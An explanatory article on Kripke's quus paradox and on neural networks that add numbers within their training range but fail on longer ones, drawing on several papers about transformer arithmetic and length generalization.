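# Neural networks that fail to add longer numbers, as real cases of Kripke's quus

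## Kripke's quus and how a network learns to add

Quus, or quaddition, is a function that the American philosopher Saul Kripke made up in 1982. It gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. Kripke used it to ask what makes it true that someone who has done only a finite number of sums was adding, and not following some other rule that agrees with addition on those sums.

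Quus was only a philosopher's thought experiment until researchers began to train small neural networks to add. Many of these networks correctly add numbers of the lengths they were trained on but get longer ones wrong. They therefore compute a quus-like function, meaning one that matches addition on the cases used so far and differs on some later case. There is dispute over whether the networks are real cases of what Kripke imagined, and over the underlying question of when a network has learned the rule for addition rather than something that only matches addition on the numbers it has seen.

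### The sceptic's case

Kripke's example comes from *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, a short book about a paradox in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work: on some reading of a rule, any action at all can count as following it. Kripke asks us to suppose that a person has so far added only numbers below 57. The figure is arbitrary. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) points out, there will always be some such number, because people are finite and the numbers are not. The person now meets 68 + 57 for the first time, works it out, and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have answered 5, because all along she has used "+" for quus, which Kripke writes as ⊕:

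x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

Her past answers cannot show whether she meant plus or quus, because each is both the sum and the "quum" of the numbers she was given.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* separates two senses in which 125 may be the correct answer. It is arithmetically correct because it is the sum of 68 and 57, and the sceptic agrees. We suppose it is also the correct answer to the question "68 + 57", given what the person means by "+", and the sceptic denies only this second claim.

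Kripke grants that the suggestion is wild and no doubt false, but he argues that if it is false, some fact about the person must make it false. That fact must determine that she meant plus rather than quus, and it must show why she is justified in answering 125.

On the standard interpretation, Kripke's sceptic is asking what makes it true that a person meant plus, not how anybody could find this out. Kripke tries to rule out the second reading by having the sceptic allow that she remembers her past perfectly, calculates without slips, and has access to every fact about her behaviour and her mind that might bear on what she meant. There are, he writes, "no limitations" on the facts that she may cite. If she still cannot produce one that favours plus, the sceptic concludes that there isn't one. Claudine Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, describes an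 ongoing dispute about this interpretation between Alexander Miller, who defends it, and Hannah Ginsborg, who thinks that the argument depends on the person's inability to know that 125 is the right way to go on from her earlier answers.

Kripke considers and rejects ten candidates: the person's past answers, the instructions she had in mind, mathematical laws that hold only if "+" means plus, a mental image, her dispositions (how she would answer if asked), the workings of a calculating machine that embodies her intentions, an abstract sense that the word expresses, the greater simplicity of the plus hypothesis, an inner experience with its own feel, and a primitive state of meaning plus that reduces to nothing else. He gives dispositions the most attention. He objects, among other things, that they are finite, since nobody is disposed to add numbers too long to take in, and that they include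 a person's mistakes. With every candidate rejected, the sceptic concludes that nobody means anything by any word. Kripke found this conclusion intolerable and proposed, on Wittgenstein's behalf, that we may still say someone means plus when her answers agree often enough with her community's.

Of the rejected candidates, the one that most people reach for is that the person learned a method for adding, not a list of answers. Kripke's example of a method is counting. To add x and y, she counts out x marbles, counts out y more, pushes the heaps together and counts the lot. The sceptic replies that by "count" she may have meant "quount", an operation that matches counting on the heaps she has met so far and departs from it on larger ones. In *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, a teaching handout, the philosopher Ted Sider lists a more advanced method as a possible answer, adding in columns with a carry.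 *Kripkenstein*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame, gives two reasons why this does no better. Plenty of people mean addition by "+" without being able to state any such method, and the method uses further symbols, which the sceptic can reinterpret in turn. Perhaps by "carry" the person meant an operation that passes a 1 to the next column in sums no longer than those she has done, and drops it in longer ones. Although this is absurd as an account of a human being, it is a testable hypothesis about what a machine might do.

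### Addition one column at a time

A person using the school method adds numbers of any length by repeating one small step for each column, starting with the units. The step takes a digit from each number and an incoming carry, which is 0 for the first column. It returns a digit to write down and a carry for the next column to the left. If the two digits and the carry total less than ten, she writes the total and carries 0. Otherwise, she writes the total minus ten and carries 1. The carry never exceeds 1, since the largest possible total is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19.

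For 68 + 57, the units column has 8, 7 and no carry, which total 15, so she writes 5 and carries 1. The tens column has 6, 5 and the carried 1, which total 12, so she writes 2 and carries 1. No digits remain, so the last carry becomes the leading 1 and the answer is 125.

Each step has 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases, because there are ten possibilities for each of the two digits and two for the carry. Someone who knows those cases, and knows to repeat the step until the digits run out, can add any two numbers. The table for the step stays at 200 entries however long the numbers are. A table of whole sums would need 10,000 entries to cover the ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and 10^40 to cover pairs of numbers with up to twenty digits, which is too many for any table to hold.

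Addition is harder than 200 separate facts because the columns depend on one another. The dependence is strongest where the two digits total nine. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026), a paper on reasoning failures in another kind of language model, explains that such a column passes on whatever carry it receives. For example, 444 + 555 is 999, but 445 + 555 is 1000, because the carry from the units runs through every column and changes every digit. In a longer sum a carry can travel further, and someone who writes the answer from left to right has to know about it before writing the first digit.

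### Training a transformer on sums

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of symbols and uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to compute a probability for each symbol that might come next. Researchers write out sums as text and adjust the weights until the network continues the text correctly, rather than programming it to add.

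Seine Shintani (2026) built a small, fully specified network to study how addition fails, described in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*. The training text consists of strings such as "49+07=056", one for each of the 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, with leading zeros so that all the strings have the same length. The program first cuts each string into tokens, the units that the network reads and writes. Here every digit and sign is a separate token, whereas large language models often combine several digits into one. Each token has an ID number, and for each ID the network stores a vector, a list of values that it uses in its calculations.

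Training then works by next-token prediction. Given "49+07=", the network assigns a probability to every possible next character. The correct one is 0, and if the network gave it probability p, the training program computes a penalty of −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls. The program adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this many times with fresh batches of strings. The trained network answers a new sum one character at a time, adding each character to the string before predicting the next, until the answer is complete.

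The penalty depends only on the characters in the training strings. A network that computes a quus-like function can therefore do exactly as well in training as a network that adds, as long as the function agrees with addition on all of those strings.

A network learns to add more easily if it writes the answer backwards, units first, as people do when they add by hand. Each new digit then depends only on one column and the carry into it, whereas a network that writes the answer in the usual order has to produce the leading digit before it has written out any of the carries. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) compares the two orders. With the usual order, accuracy levelled off at slightly over 85% even with 10,000 training examples. Networks that wrote the units first did much better and needed far fewer examples.

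A scratchpad can also help. The network writes out intermediate steps before its answer and can then read them back as part of the string. In the basic format of *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023), each column gets a line with the incoming carry, the two digits and their total. For 68 + 57, the lines would be 0 + 8 + 7 = 15 and 1 + 6 + 5 = 12, followed by the answer, 125. The training strings now show the column method worked through for particular sums, instead of only questions and answers.

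A transformer also needs information about each token's position, which is supplied by a position encoding. Attention, the operation that brings information from one token to bear on another, does not take account of order by itself, and order matters in arithmetic, since 49 and 94 contain the same digits. In the simplest position encoding, the network has a second set of vectors, one for each place in the string, and adds the vector for the place to the vector for the token. *Understanding Language Model Mechanisms Through the MicroGPT Framework*, a plain introduction to the teaching program on which Shintani based the model, illustrates this with the name "Emma", in which the two m's are the same token and differ only in position.

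Under the simple scheme, training adjusts only the vectors for places that occur in the training strings. In a training string such as "49+07=056", the plus sign is the third character, and the string ends at the ninth. In "201+760=0961", the plus sign is the fourth character, and the last three characters are in places whose vectors training never adjusted. Other encodings record how far apart two tokens are, or give digits in the same column the same label, and the choice of encoding greatly affects how well a network adds longer numbers.

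Training also depends on chance, because the weights start from random values. A number called the random seed sets those values and often the order of the examples. Two networks with the same design and training sums but different seeds end up with different weights, and they may give different answers to sums that weren't in the training set, so researchers usually train several copies. Shintani used five or ten seeds for each comparison.

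### Why longer numbers make a clean test

A network's training range is the set of lengths, in digits, of the numbers it was trained on. New sums with numbers of those lengths test the network inside the range, while sums with longer numbers test length generalization. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply Kripke's argument directly to language models. They trained models on numbers of up to 6, 15, 20 or 30 digits, depending on the model, and tested them on numbers one to four digits longer.

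They scored the answers by exact match, which counts an answer as right only if every digit is right. For 68 + 57, an answer of 124 scores zero. Scoring each digit separately can give a network a lot of credit, for instance for the easy zeros at the front of a padded answer, even if it never gets a whole sum right. But exact match also makes accuracy fall as answers get longer, even if the error rate per digit stays the same. Suppose a network carries out the column method and gets each digit right 99% of the time, independently of the others. It will then get about 95% of five-digit answers entirely right, 82% of twenty-digit answers and 67% of forty-digit answers. A gradual decline with length is therefore what one would expect from a network that uses the right method but makes occasional mistakes. A length cliff, a sudden fall in accuracy just past the training range, needs some other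 explanation.

There are a trillion pairs of six-digit numbers, counting those with leading zeros, and Barman and colleagues typically trained on 50,000 sums, so a model that correctly answers new six-digit sums cannot be reciting stored answers. But success inside the training range does not show whether the model would add longer numbers correctly. Shintani illustrates this with a very simple program that has no neural network. The program collects the one-column cases that occur in a random 80% of the two-digit sums and uses them to rebuild the answers to the other 20%. It gets all of them right, because the 80% already contain every case it needs.

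The same observation makes longer numbers a good test. All 200 cases of the column step appear somewhere in the 10,000 two-digit sums, so if a network trained on all of those sums gets a three-digit sum wrong, the reason can't be that it never saw the relevant digits and carry. A longer sum repeats the same step more times. Barman and colleagues say that extra digits change the size of the input but not the rule, and the correct answer is fixed in advance for every length. This is rarely true of language, where a new kind of sentence may bring new conventions and people can disagree about the correct continuation.

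The test is imperfect, as Barman and colleagues acknowledge, because a network has to read a longer number before adding it and might fail at the reading. Shintani's padded strings allow a partial check, since writing 49 + 7 as "049+007=0056" changes the layout but not the numbers. The difficulty also extends beyond small models trained only on sums. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found that the leading commercial models they tested, including GPT-5, also lost accuracy as the numbers got longer.

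Researchers who work on length generalization have noticed the close resemblance to Kripke's story. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025), a mathematical paper on extending functions to longer lists, opens with quus and goes on to discuss networks that fail on inputs longer than those in training. He and Wu (2026), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, remark that nothing in a child's experience of small sums counts against quus, yet she carries on with plus. For a network, the finite set of training sums corresponds to the person's past sums, and the longer sums correspond to 68 + 57. Kripke's sceptic had to grant, for the sake of argument, full access to the facts about the person. With a network we come much closer to having such access, because the training sums are on file, the weights can be inspected, and anyone with the network can give it a longer sum and check the answer.

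## What trained networks compute when the numbers get longer

A network that gets every longer sum wrong may be following some rule other than addition, or no rule at all, and its exact-match score is zero either way. Barman and colleagues report that accuracy collapses past the training range, but their scores count both unreadable answers and wrong numbers as errors, so they do not show what the models compute instead. Other researchers have examined the wrong answers themselves.

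### How a very small network fails

Shintani trained single-layer networks on all 10,000 two-digit sums. These sums include every case of the column step, but the networks still got almost every three-digit sum wrong. To find out why, Shintani tested them on sets of sums that each added one new difficulty, then added training data meant to remove that difficulty.

The networks first failed when the layout changed, before the numbers themselves got any longer. Those with the simple position encoding got 92% of two-digit sums right in their training format, but only 0.08% when the same sums were padded to three digits, as in "049+007=0056". Three other position encodings, all designed with arithmetic in mind, did no better. Only adding the padded strings to the training data helped. This raised accuracy on the padded sums to 44%, but accuracy in the original format fell to 59%. The networks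 still got none of the simplest three-digit sums right, those with no carry into the hundreds.

Once networks were trained on both layouts, a second fault appeared in the hundreds digit. Two numbers below 100 add up to at most 198, so every training answer has 0 or 1 in the hundreds place, and it is 1 exactly when the tens column produces a carry. A network can therefore get all the training answers right by writing the carry there, without adding the hundreds digits of the two numbers, which are always 0 in training. Shintani describes the hundreds place in such a network as a carry flag.

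The evidence comes partly from the network's logits, the scores it gives to each possible next character before converting them into probabilities. At the hundreds place of genuine three-digit sums, Shintani subtracted the logit of the correct digit from the logit of the flag digit. The average margins on three sets of test sums were 288.0, 98.9 and 238.8, all in favour of the flag. Even a margin of 98.9 makes the flag digit about 10^43 times as probable as the correct one. Shintani then trained the networks further on sums chosen to correct this error, and the margins changed to −109.9, −105.2 and −30.1. The same amount of extra training on sums of the old kind left the margins positive, so the change came from the content of the new data rather than from the extra training.

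Correcting the hundreds digit did little to make whole answers correct. On three-digit sums with no carry into the hundreds, the share of answers with the top two digits right rose from almost zero to 69%, but exact match reached only 3%. When the top two digits were right, both of the lower digits were right only 5% of the time. Extra training on the upper digits alone barely helped, and training on the lower digits alone helped somewhat. Training on the lower digits together with the correct upper ones worked best, raising exact match to between 54% and 70%, depending on the kind of sum. Shintani repeated this comparison in a larger, two-layer network, and the methods ranked in the same order. Among the remaining errors in which the top two digits were right, at least 95% involved only the tens digit. It tended to be too low when the tens column produced no carry and too high when it did.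 A final round of training on data aimed at this error raised accuracy on the hardest sums, those that carry into the thousands, from 66% to 82%.

These results call for caution because the networks have only one or two layers, and several of the variants fit even the training range poorly. Accuracy on two-digit sums was 43% with an encoding meant to mark digits, and 9% with no position encoding. A network that cannot add two-digit numbers has not learned a function that agrees with addition so far, so its errors on three-digit sums are weak evidence of how it would extend one. By the later stages, Shintani had also taught the networks about upper digits that no two-digit sum contains. The errors in joining digits therefore show how training on longer sums can go wrong, not how a network trained only on short sums handles longer ones. The carry flag finding bears most directly on Kripke,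 because the training data there fit two rules equally well and the network's outputs followed the wrong one.

### Adding only the last two digits

Suppose a network used the hundreds place as a carry flag and otherwise carried out the column method correctly. It would then compute this function, where "mod 100" means the remainder on division by 100, or in other words the last two digits:

f(x, y) = (x mod 100) + (y mod 100)

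One of Shintani's test sums is 289 + 173. The units are 9 + 3 = 12, so the network writes 2 and carries 1. The tens are 8 + 7 + 1 = 16, so it writes 6 and carries 1. The hundreds should be 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, which gives 462. A network that writes only the carry in the hundreds place answers 162, which is 89 + 73.

| Sum | Plus | Quus | Last two digits only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 + 7 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
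| 68 + 57 | 125 | 5 | 125 |
| 289 + 173 | 462 | 5 | 162 |
| 201 + 760 | 961 | 5 | 61 |

This function gives the same answer as plus whenever both numbers are below 100. If either number is 100 or more, its answer is always too small by at least 100. It is a quus-like function, with its boundary at 100 instead of 57. It is much less contrived than quus, because a learner who has only seen two-digit numbers has never had to add a hundreds digit, whereas nobody has a reason to start answering 5.

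Shintani's networks don't compute this function exactly. If they did, they would get every padded two-digit sum right, since the function agrees with plus there. But after training on both layouts, the networks with the simple encoding still got more than half of those sums wrong, and these errors fit neither plus nor the function. Shintani found a regular mistake in one digit, along with other mistakes that have other causes.

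### Networks that drop the leading digits

Some networks follow a rule of this kind almost perfectly. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *It Ain't That Bad*, trained three-layer transformers on 10,000 three-digit sums, padding every number with zeros to a fixed width and writing the answers units first. The networks got close to 100% of new three-digit sums right and none of the longer ones. In the longer sums, they ignored the digits above the hundreds. For example, a network that correctly gave 1,054 for 349 + 705 also gave 1,054 for 1,349 + 2,705, instead of 4,054.

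Xu and colleagues then ran the trained network on every pair of numbers below 10,000, which is 100 million sums, and compared the outputs with the function (x mod 1000) + (y mod 1000). They matched for every pair. Changing the thousands digits hardly affected even the probabilities the network gave to the digits of its answer. Larger networks and larger training sets led to the same function. A network trained on multiplication made the corresponding mistake, giving 32,768 for 3,128 × 4,256, the product of 128 and 256.

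The padding probably explains why these outputs are so much cleaner than Shintani's. In Shintani's experiment, a longer number moved the later characters to new places in the string. Here the layout stayed the same, and the thousands place held a 0 in every training string, so the only new thing about a four-digit number was a nonzero digit in that place.

A second paper, *Relating the Seemingly Unrelated* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), tries to explain the pattern. A network with the simple position encoding (absolute positions) learns a separate function for each place in the answer. When the training numbers have at most n digits, place n + 1 of the answer holds only a carry, 0 or 1, and every higher place holds 0. The paper argues that the network will keep filling these places the same way when the numbers are longer, and will therefore compute (x mod 10^n) + (y mod 10^n).

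The proof contains a small error. It works out each digit of the answer from that digit's column and the column to its right, so it misses any carry that began further right and would give 445 + 555 as 900. This does not affect the argument about the higher places. A more important gap is that the conclusion does not follow from the training data. A network that could correctly add a 7 in a place that had always held 0 would have done equally well in training, so the claim rests on the experiments.

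Experiments by Xu and colleagues strongly support the comparison with quus. They trained six-layer networks on numbers of four, five, six or seven digits, or some mixture of these lengths, then tested them on numbers of up to nine digits. On every length past the training range, the networks' answers scored 0% when marked as sums, but between 99.5% and 100% when marked against the function that drops the leading digits.

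In a more surprising test from the 2024 paper, the researchers trained networks to add two numbers and give only the remainder on division by a fixed number p. If a network trained on four-digit numbers keeps only the last four digits of longer ones, its answer is right only when the dropped parts add up to a multiple of p. For p = 100 they always do, so the predicted accuracy is 100%. For p = 150 they do about one time in three, and for p = 101 about one time in a hundred. On six- to nine-digit numbers, the networks scored 100%, between 32% and 34%, and about 1%, respectively. For five-digit numbers and p = 101, the predicted accuracy is exactly zero, and the network scored 0.0%. Each number loses one digit in this case, and the two dropped digits would have to add up to a multiple of 101, but their sum is always between 2 and 18.

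The networks trained with p = 100 and p = 101 both drop the leading digits of longer numbers. This is harmless for p = 100, so that network scores 100% on nine-digit numbers and seems to have learned a general rule, while the network with p = 101 scores 1% and seems to have learned nothing that extends to them. Accuracy on longer numbers is thus a poor guide to the function a network computes, unless someone checks the outputs against a specific alternative function.

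The findings above concern networks that use absolute positions. For networks whose encodings record relative distance or label columns, the 2024 paper predicts correct addition at every length. It cites other researchers' experiments in which such networks added numbers much longer than those in training.

### Departures that are not at a length boundary

A function can agree with plus on all the training sums and differ from it on other sums of the same length, although Kripke's quus changes at a particular size of number and most of the experiments look for a change at a particular length. In two further versions of their 2023 experiment, Xu and colleagues kept the numbers the same length and fixed one digit. If the units digit was 0 in every training number, the trained network treated the units digit of any number as 0, so that 349 + 705 would come out as 340 + 700 = 1,040. If the tens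 digit was always 0, it treated the tens digit as 0, so that 349 + 725 would come out as 309 + 705 = 1,014. In both versions the networks got 100% of sums like those in training right and 0% of the others. The errors in these experiments depend on which digits varied in training, and length is just the most common reason why some did not.

Networks can also depart from addition on numbers shorter than those they trained on. One network in the 2024 paper trained only on pairs of four-digit numbers. It got 100% of four-digit sums right but only 73% of three-digit sums. The paper describes a more extreme case, in which both numbers in every training sum begin with a 6 or higher. Every training answer then begins with a carried 1, and the network also writes a 1 in front of the answers to shorter sums. In *Mastering Symbolic Operations* (2023), Weng, Zhu and colleagues trained the language model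 T5 on sums with 10 to 20 digits and found that it did worse on both shorter and longer numbers.

Departures from addition are hardest to find when they occur only on rare inputs. An early example is the Neural GPU, a network that applies the same small operation repeatedly to the whole string, with more repetitions for longer strings. Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, trained it on binary numbers of up to 20 digits. It then got 100% of their test sums right on 2,000-digit binary numbers, while two rival designs scored 0%. On this evidence the Neural GPU had learned to add, and it did better on the usual test of length generalization than most transformers have since.

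A year later, *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price et al., 2016) reported that Neural GPUs still failed on certain structured inputs. Some added long random numbers correctly but failed when a carry had to travel through many columns. A network trained on decimal multiplication was almost perfect on random numbers of up to 100 digits and gave the right answer for 2 × 2, but it could fail when each 2 had a long row of zeros in front of it.

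Random testing misses such failures because long numbers do not usually produce long carries. In binary, a column passes on a carry from the right if exactly one of its two digits is 1, which happens half the time in random numbers. A carry therefore has a one in 2^30 chance, or about one in a billion, of getting through the next 30 columns. Even when the numbers have 2,000 digits, only about one random sum in two million contains a carry that long. A test of 10,000 random sums will almost certainly contain none, so a network whose only error is dropping carries after 30 columns would get a perfect score. Long carries are even rarer in decimal, where a column passes on a carry only if its digits total nine, which happens one time in ten.

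A test has to deliberately include sums with sustained carries. Shintani's simple program for rebuilding answers from one-column cases was perfect on a random selection of two-digit sums, but when Shintani instead held back the sums with sustained carries, it got none of them right. Long numbers chosen at random are a weak test of whether a network handles every carry, though they are a good test of whether it can cope with more columns.

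### Which errors deserve the name

A network that always writes the most probable character gives the same answer to a sum every time, so its outputs form a function, however irregular. If that function is right on the training range and wrong somewhere else, it is quus-like by definition. Nearly every failure qualifies in this loose sense. The comparison with Kripke is more informative when someone can state the function without listing its outputs and use it to predict the network's wrong answer to a new sum. The sceptic's hypothesis about quus meets both conditions, since it is stated as a rule and implies that the answer to 68 + 57 is 5.

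The networks that drop leading digits meet this standard, as do those that drop the units or the tens. They are right on the training range, and a short formula predicts almost every answer outside it. Shintani's networks meet it only in part. The carry flag predicts the hundreds digit but not the rest of the answer, and even the best network got 8% of the sums in the training format wrong. The Neural GPU is quus-like in the plain sense that it agrees with plus on the sums it has done and differs on some later ones. Its errors are harder to put in a formula, but they are tied to a recognisable kind of sum.

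Bie and colleagues found scattered errors when they asked commercial models of 2025 to add numbers of up to 100 digits. One common type was a carry mistake in a borderline column, where the model carried although the column totalled only 9, or failed to carry although it totalled 10. In 352 + 241, for example, a mistaken carry from the tens would turn 593 into 693. Most of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1 were of this type, and they looked like independent accidents. If a model makes a mistake on each borderline column independently with probability p, it should get a sum with n such columns right with probability (1 − p)^n, and the results largely agreed with this. No alternative to addition predicts which of those columns will go wrong, so there is little reason to say that the model was following one.

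Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a related account in which the slips are not independent. They suppose that small inaccuracies in attention add up as the string gets longer, until they produce a wrong token. Their formula has two adjustable numbers and predicts that accuracy stays near 100% for short problems and then falls. It matched three leading models on most of the eight tasks they tried. Plain addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, perhaps because that model changes its method as the numbers get longer. If they are right, an accuracy curve that stays high and then falls is not enough to show that a network computes a different function, because accumulated small errors can produce the same shape. One also needs to look at the wrong answers.

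Another common error in the commercial models is only partly regular. Bie and colleagues found that many wrong answers were correct sums of misaligned numbers, as if someone adding on paper had written one number a place or more too far to the left. Adding 555,555 and 123,456 with the second number moved one place gives 1,790,115 instead of 679,011. Most of the errors of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were misalignments. These errors are partly predictable, since GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three and was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. But the models aligned other numbers of the same length correctly, so we can describe the wrong answers as "add with one number shifted" but cannot fully predict when they will occur. It is also hard to call any error of a commercial model quus-like in the strict sense, because outsiders do not know which sums were in its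 training data and so cannot say where the cases used so far end.

Failures to stop or to format the answer are the weakest examples of quus. Some models in the same study produced answers at least 50% longer than the correct one, and occasionally thousands of digits long. Others, in the experiments by Barman and colleagues, may have written something that was not a whole number. Quus gives every pair of numbers a definite value, and the sceptic's challenge is to say why that value is not the right one. A model that writes digits until it runs out of room, or writes no number, has not given a different value for the sum.

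## The view that these failures are real quus cases

Barman and colleagues draw a broader comparison with Kripke. They hold that any system that learns addition only from examples is in the position of Kripke's adder, and that the sceptic's argument should lead us to expect it to fail on longer numbers. They do not ask which wrong function a network computes.

Their argument starts from how language models learn. A model has no definition of "+" to consult, only the strings in which the sign occurs, so it is a practical example of Wittgenstein's suggestion that the meaning of an expression lies in its use. Its training sums, like the adder's past sums, do not determine how it should continue with new numbers. Further testing doesn't determine this either, because a network that passes a test on slightly longer numbers has still given only a finite number of correct answers, which leave open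 how it should add numbers that are longer still.

The argument so far would apply even to a network that never made a mistake. To reach a conclusion about actual networks, Barman and colleagues add an empirical premise. They hold that a system that had acquired the rule would extend it to longer numbers, or at worst lose accuracy gradually as it ran short of memory or numerical precision. Networks show a length cliff instead, so they infer that the networks have learned regularities that hold only near the training range.

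Part of their evidence comes from earlier work on a different task. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) trained transformers to infer a function from sample points and predict its value at a new point. In training, the function's coefficients lay between −1 and 1. When the researchers doubled that range for straight-line functions, the networks' average squared error rose about 4,000-fold, from 0.000009 to 0.04, while the error of kernel ridge regression, a standard statistical method, rose about fourfold. Further outside the training range, the networks' predictions stopped at fixed upper and lower limits whatever the correct value was, much as quus returns 5 for every large sum. These limits come from a step that rescales the network's final vector to a bounded size. But networks trained without that step still failed,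 so the limits are only part of the explanation.

### The cliff in addition

Barman and colleagues took six language models already trained on general text and trained them further on addition, a step called fine-tuning. They then tested each model on 2,000 new sums inside the training range, 2,000 with numbers one or two digits longer, and 2,000 with numbers three or four digits longer. Each score is the share of answers that were exactly right, averaged over three random starts.

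| Model | Longest numbers in training | Inside the range | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | 30.2% | 0% | 0% |
| OPT-125M | 6 digits | 36.4% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

Occasional slips at a steady rate cannot explain these drops in accuracy. If Lucie's errors inside the range were independent slips, in numbers that averaged about 15 digits, then at the same rate per digit it would get about 97% of 34-digit sums right. It got 2.3% right on numbers of 33 and 34 digits. The same calculation for Llama gives about 87% on 19-digit numbers, but Llama got none right.

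GPT-2 small and OPT-125M are not quus cases, because they got only about a third of the sums right inside the training range and so never agreed with plus. Qwen3-0.6B is doubtful, because it got nearly a quarter of the sums wrong. That leaves SmolLM, Llama and Lucie, which fit the comparison with Kripke only in the loose sense, because the scores do not include the wrong answers themselves.

It is also unclear what counts as past use for these models. The text they were trained on before fine-tuning presumably included arithmetic with numbers of many lengths. If Llama's earlier training included 17-digit sums, its failure on them is not a failure on new cases in Kripke's sense. The networks that Xu and colleagues trained from scratch avoid this difficulty. They also provide better evidence that the boundary comes from the training sums, because it moved when the training range changed, whereas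 Barman and colleagues used only one training range for each model.

### Help with numbers and columns

If the models failed only because text is a poor way to present numbers, a better presentation should remove the sharp drop in accuracy on longer numbers. For the three smallest models, Barman and colleagues replaced each number in the prompt with a single token whose vector encodes the number's value. A separate decoder then wrote the answer starting with the units digit, with the digits of both numbers lined up in columns. Accuracy inside the range rose above 99% for all three models, but it was about 59% on numbers one or two digits longer and about 1.4% on numbers three or four digits longer.

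This makes GPT-2 small and OPT-125M better candidates for quus than they were without help, since they now agree with plus on nearly every sum in the range and depart from plus beyond it. However, their failure may have a mundane cause. The decoder uses a position vector for each column, and training on six-digit numbers includes no digits in the higher columns.

The larger models still read and wrote numbers as text, but the researchers added a vector for each number's value to its tokens. They also trained the models to represent carries and the length of the answer in their internal states. Qwen3-0.6B improved the most, reaching 98.5% accuracy inside the range, 73.4% on numbers one or two digits longer and 10.4% on numbers three or four digits longer. At the farthest lengths, Lucie rose to 8.2% and Llama only to 0.1%.

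The best result at those lengths came from labeling each digit with its place in the number. In a separate experiment, Barman and colleagues did this by giving Qwen3-0.6B a version of Abacus embeddings, an existing position encoding. The model scored 91.8% inside the range, 72.9% on numbers one or two digits longer, and 34.2% on numbers three or four digits longer, where the plain model scored 0%.

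Barman and colleagues call this a positive result and accept that transformers can add numbers longer than those in training, but they think it supports their diagnosis. The labels contain no instructions for carrying, but they do bias the network towards one way of extending the examples, and the researchers attribute most of the network's success to that bias. They say the same of any stronger method, since it too would add structure beyond finite use. This is a fair point about what finite data can settle, but it leaves the view with less empirical content. If a sharp drop in accuracy on longer numbers confirms that a network lacks the rule, and the absence of a drop only means that someone supplied extra structure, then no result on longer numbers could count against the view.

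The researchers also examined Llama-3.2-1B with a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to predict some quantity from a network's internal values. They used sums of numbers below 1,000 and read the values just before the model began its answer. The probe identified the last digit of the sum 12.7% of the time in the plain model, barely better than the 10% expected from guessing, and 84.8% of the time in the model with the extra number training. Yet the model with the extra training got almost every sum wrong on the longest numbers. Barman and colleagues conclude that better internal information about numbers is not enough to give a model the rule.

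The probe supports a more modest conclusion. The last digit is the only digit of a sum that never depends on a carry. For the last two digits together, the probe was right only 9.6% of the time, about the rate expected from reading the last digit and guessing the one before it. All the numbers were far shorter than the 15-digit training limit, so the probe gives no information about the model's internal state on the sums it gets wrong. Barman and colleagues concede that their probes do not fully separate a failure to represent longer numbers from a failure to add them.

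### Giving the models the rule

Kripke's adder might object that someone taught her a rule as well as examples. Barman and colleagues gave several language models a rule too, by writing the column method into the prompt. They wrote it as a procedure that is applied repeatedly to its own output. The procedure tracks what remains of each number, the carry, and the digits of the answer so far. For 68 + 57, the remaining numbers go from 68 and 57 to 6 and 5 and then to nothing, while the answer grows from "5" to "25". The final carry makes it 125. The models had to write out these values at every step and then give the sum.

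Qwen3-32B did best, getting 90% of five-digit sums right but only 39% of 35-digit sums. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to 0% over the same lengths. Only 24 of Qwen's 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct sequence of states. Over all the lengths tested, Qwen removed the used digits correctly more than 99.9% of the time. It got the new carry right in only 49.4% of steps, about as often as if it had always written 0, and the new answer digit right in 14.2%. For 55,900 + 40,560, it put a 0 at the front of the answer at every step, so its last state implied a total of 100,000, but it then wrote the correct sum, 96,460.

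Qwen did not get most of its correct sums by following the rule in the prompt. This is good evidence that a model can be given a rule without following it, and it fits Kripke's point that a stated rule is one more string of symbols that needs interpreting. It is much weaker evidence of quus, because accuracy fell gradually, from 90% to 39% over thirty digits, and there is no known training boundary at which to look for a change of function. The stated rule even helped Qwen with the longest numbers. Without the rule, Qwen got 26% of 35-digit sums right when asked only for the sum and 14% when asked to work step by step in its own way.

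Barman and colleagues also switched off Qwen's thinking mode, in which the model writes out extended reasoning before it answers. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports that thinking makes a large difference. Models were given a list of words, each paired with a number, and had to keep a running total as words were named one at a time. Without thinking, Qwen3-32B fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns, although it almost always got the first step right. With thinking, GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues attribute such failures to execution, since the models already had the plan and the information they needed.

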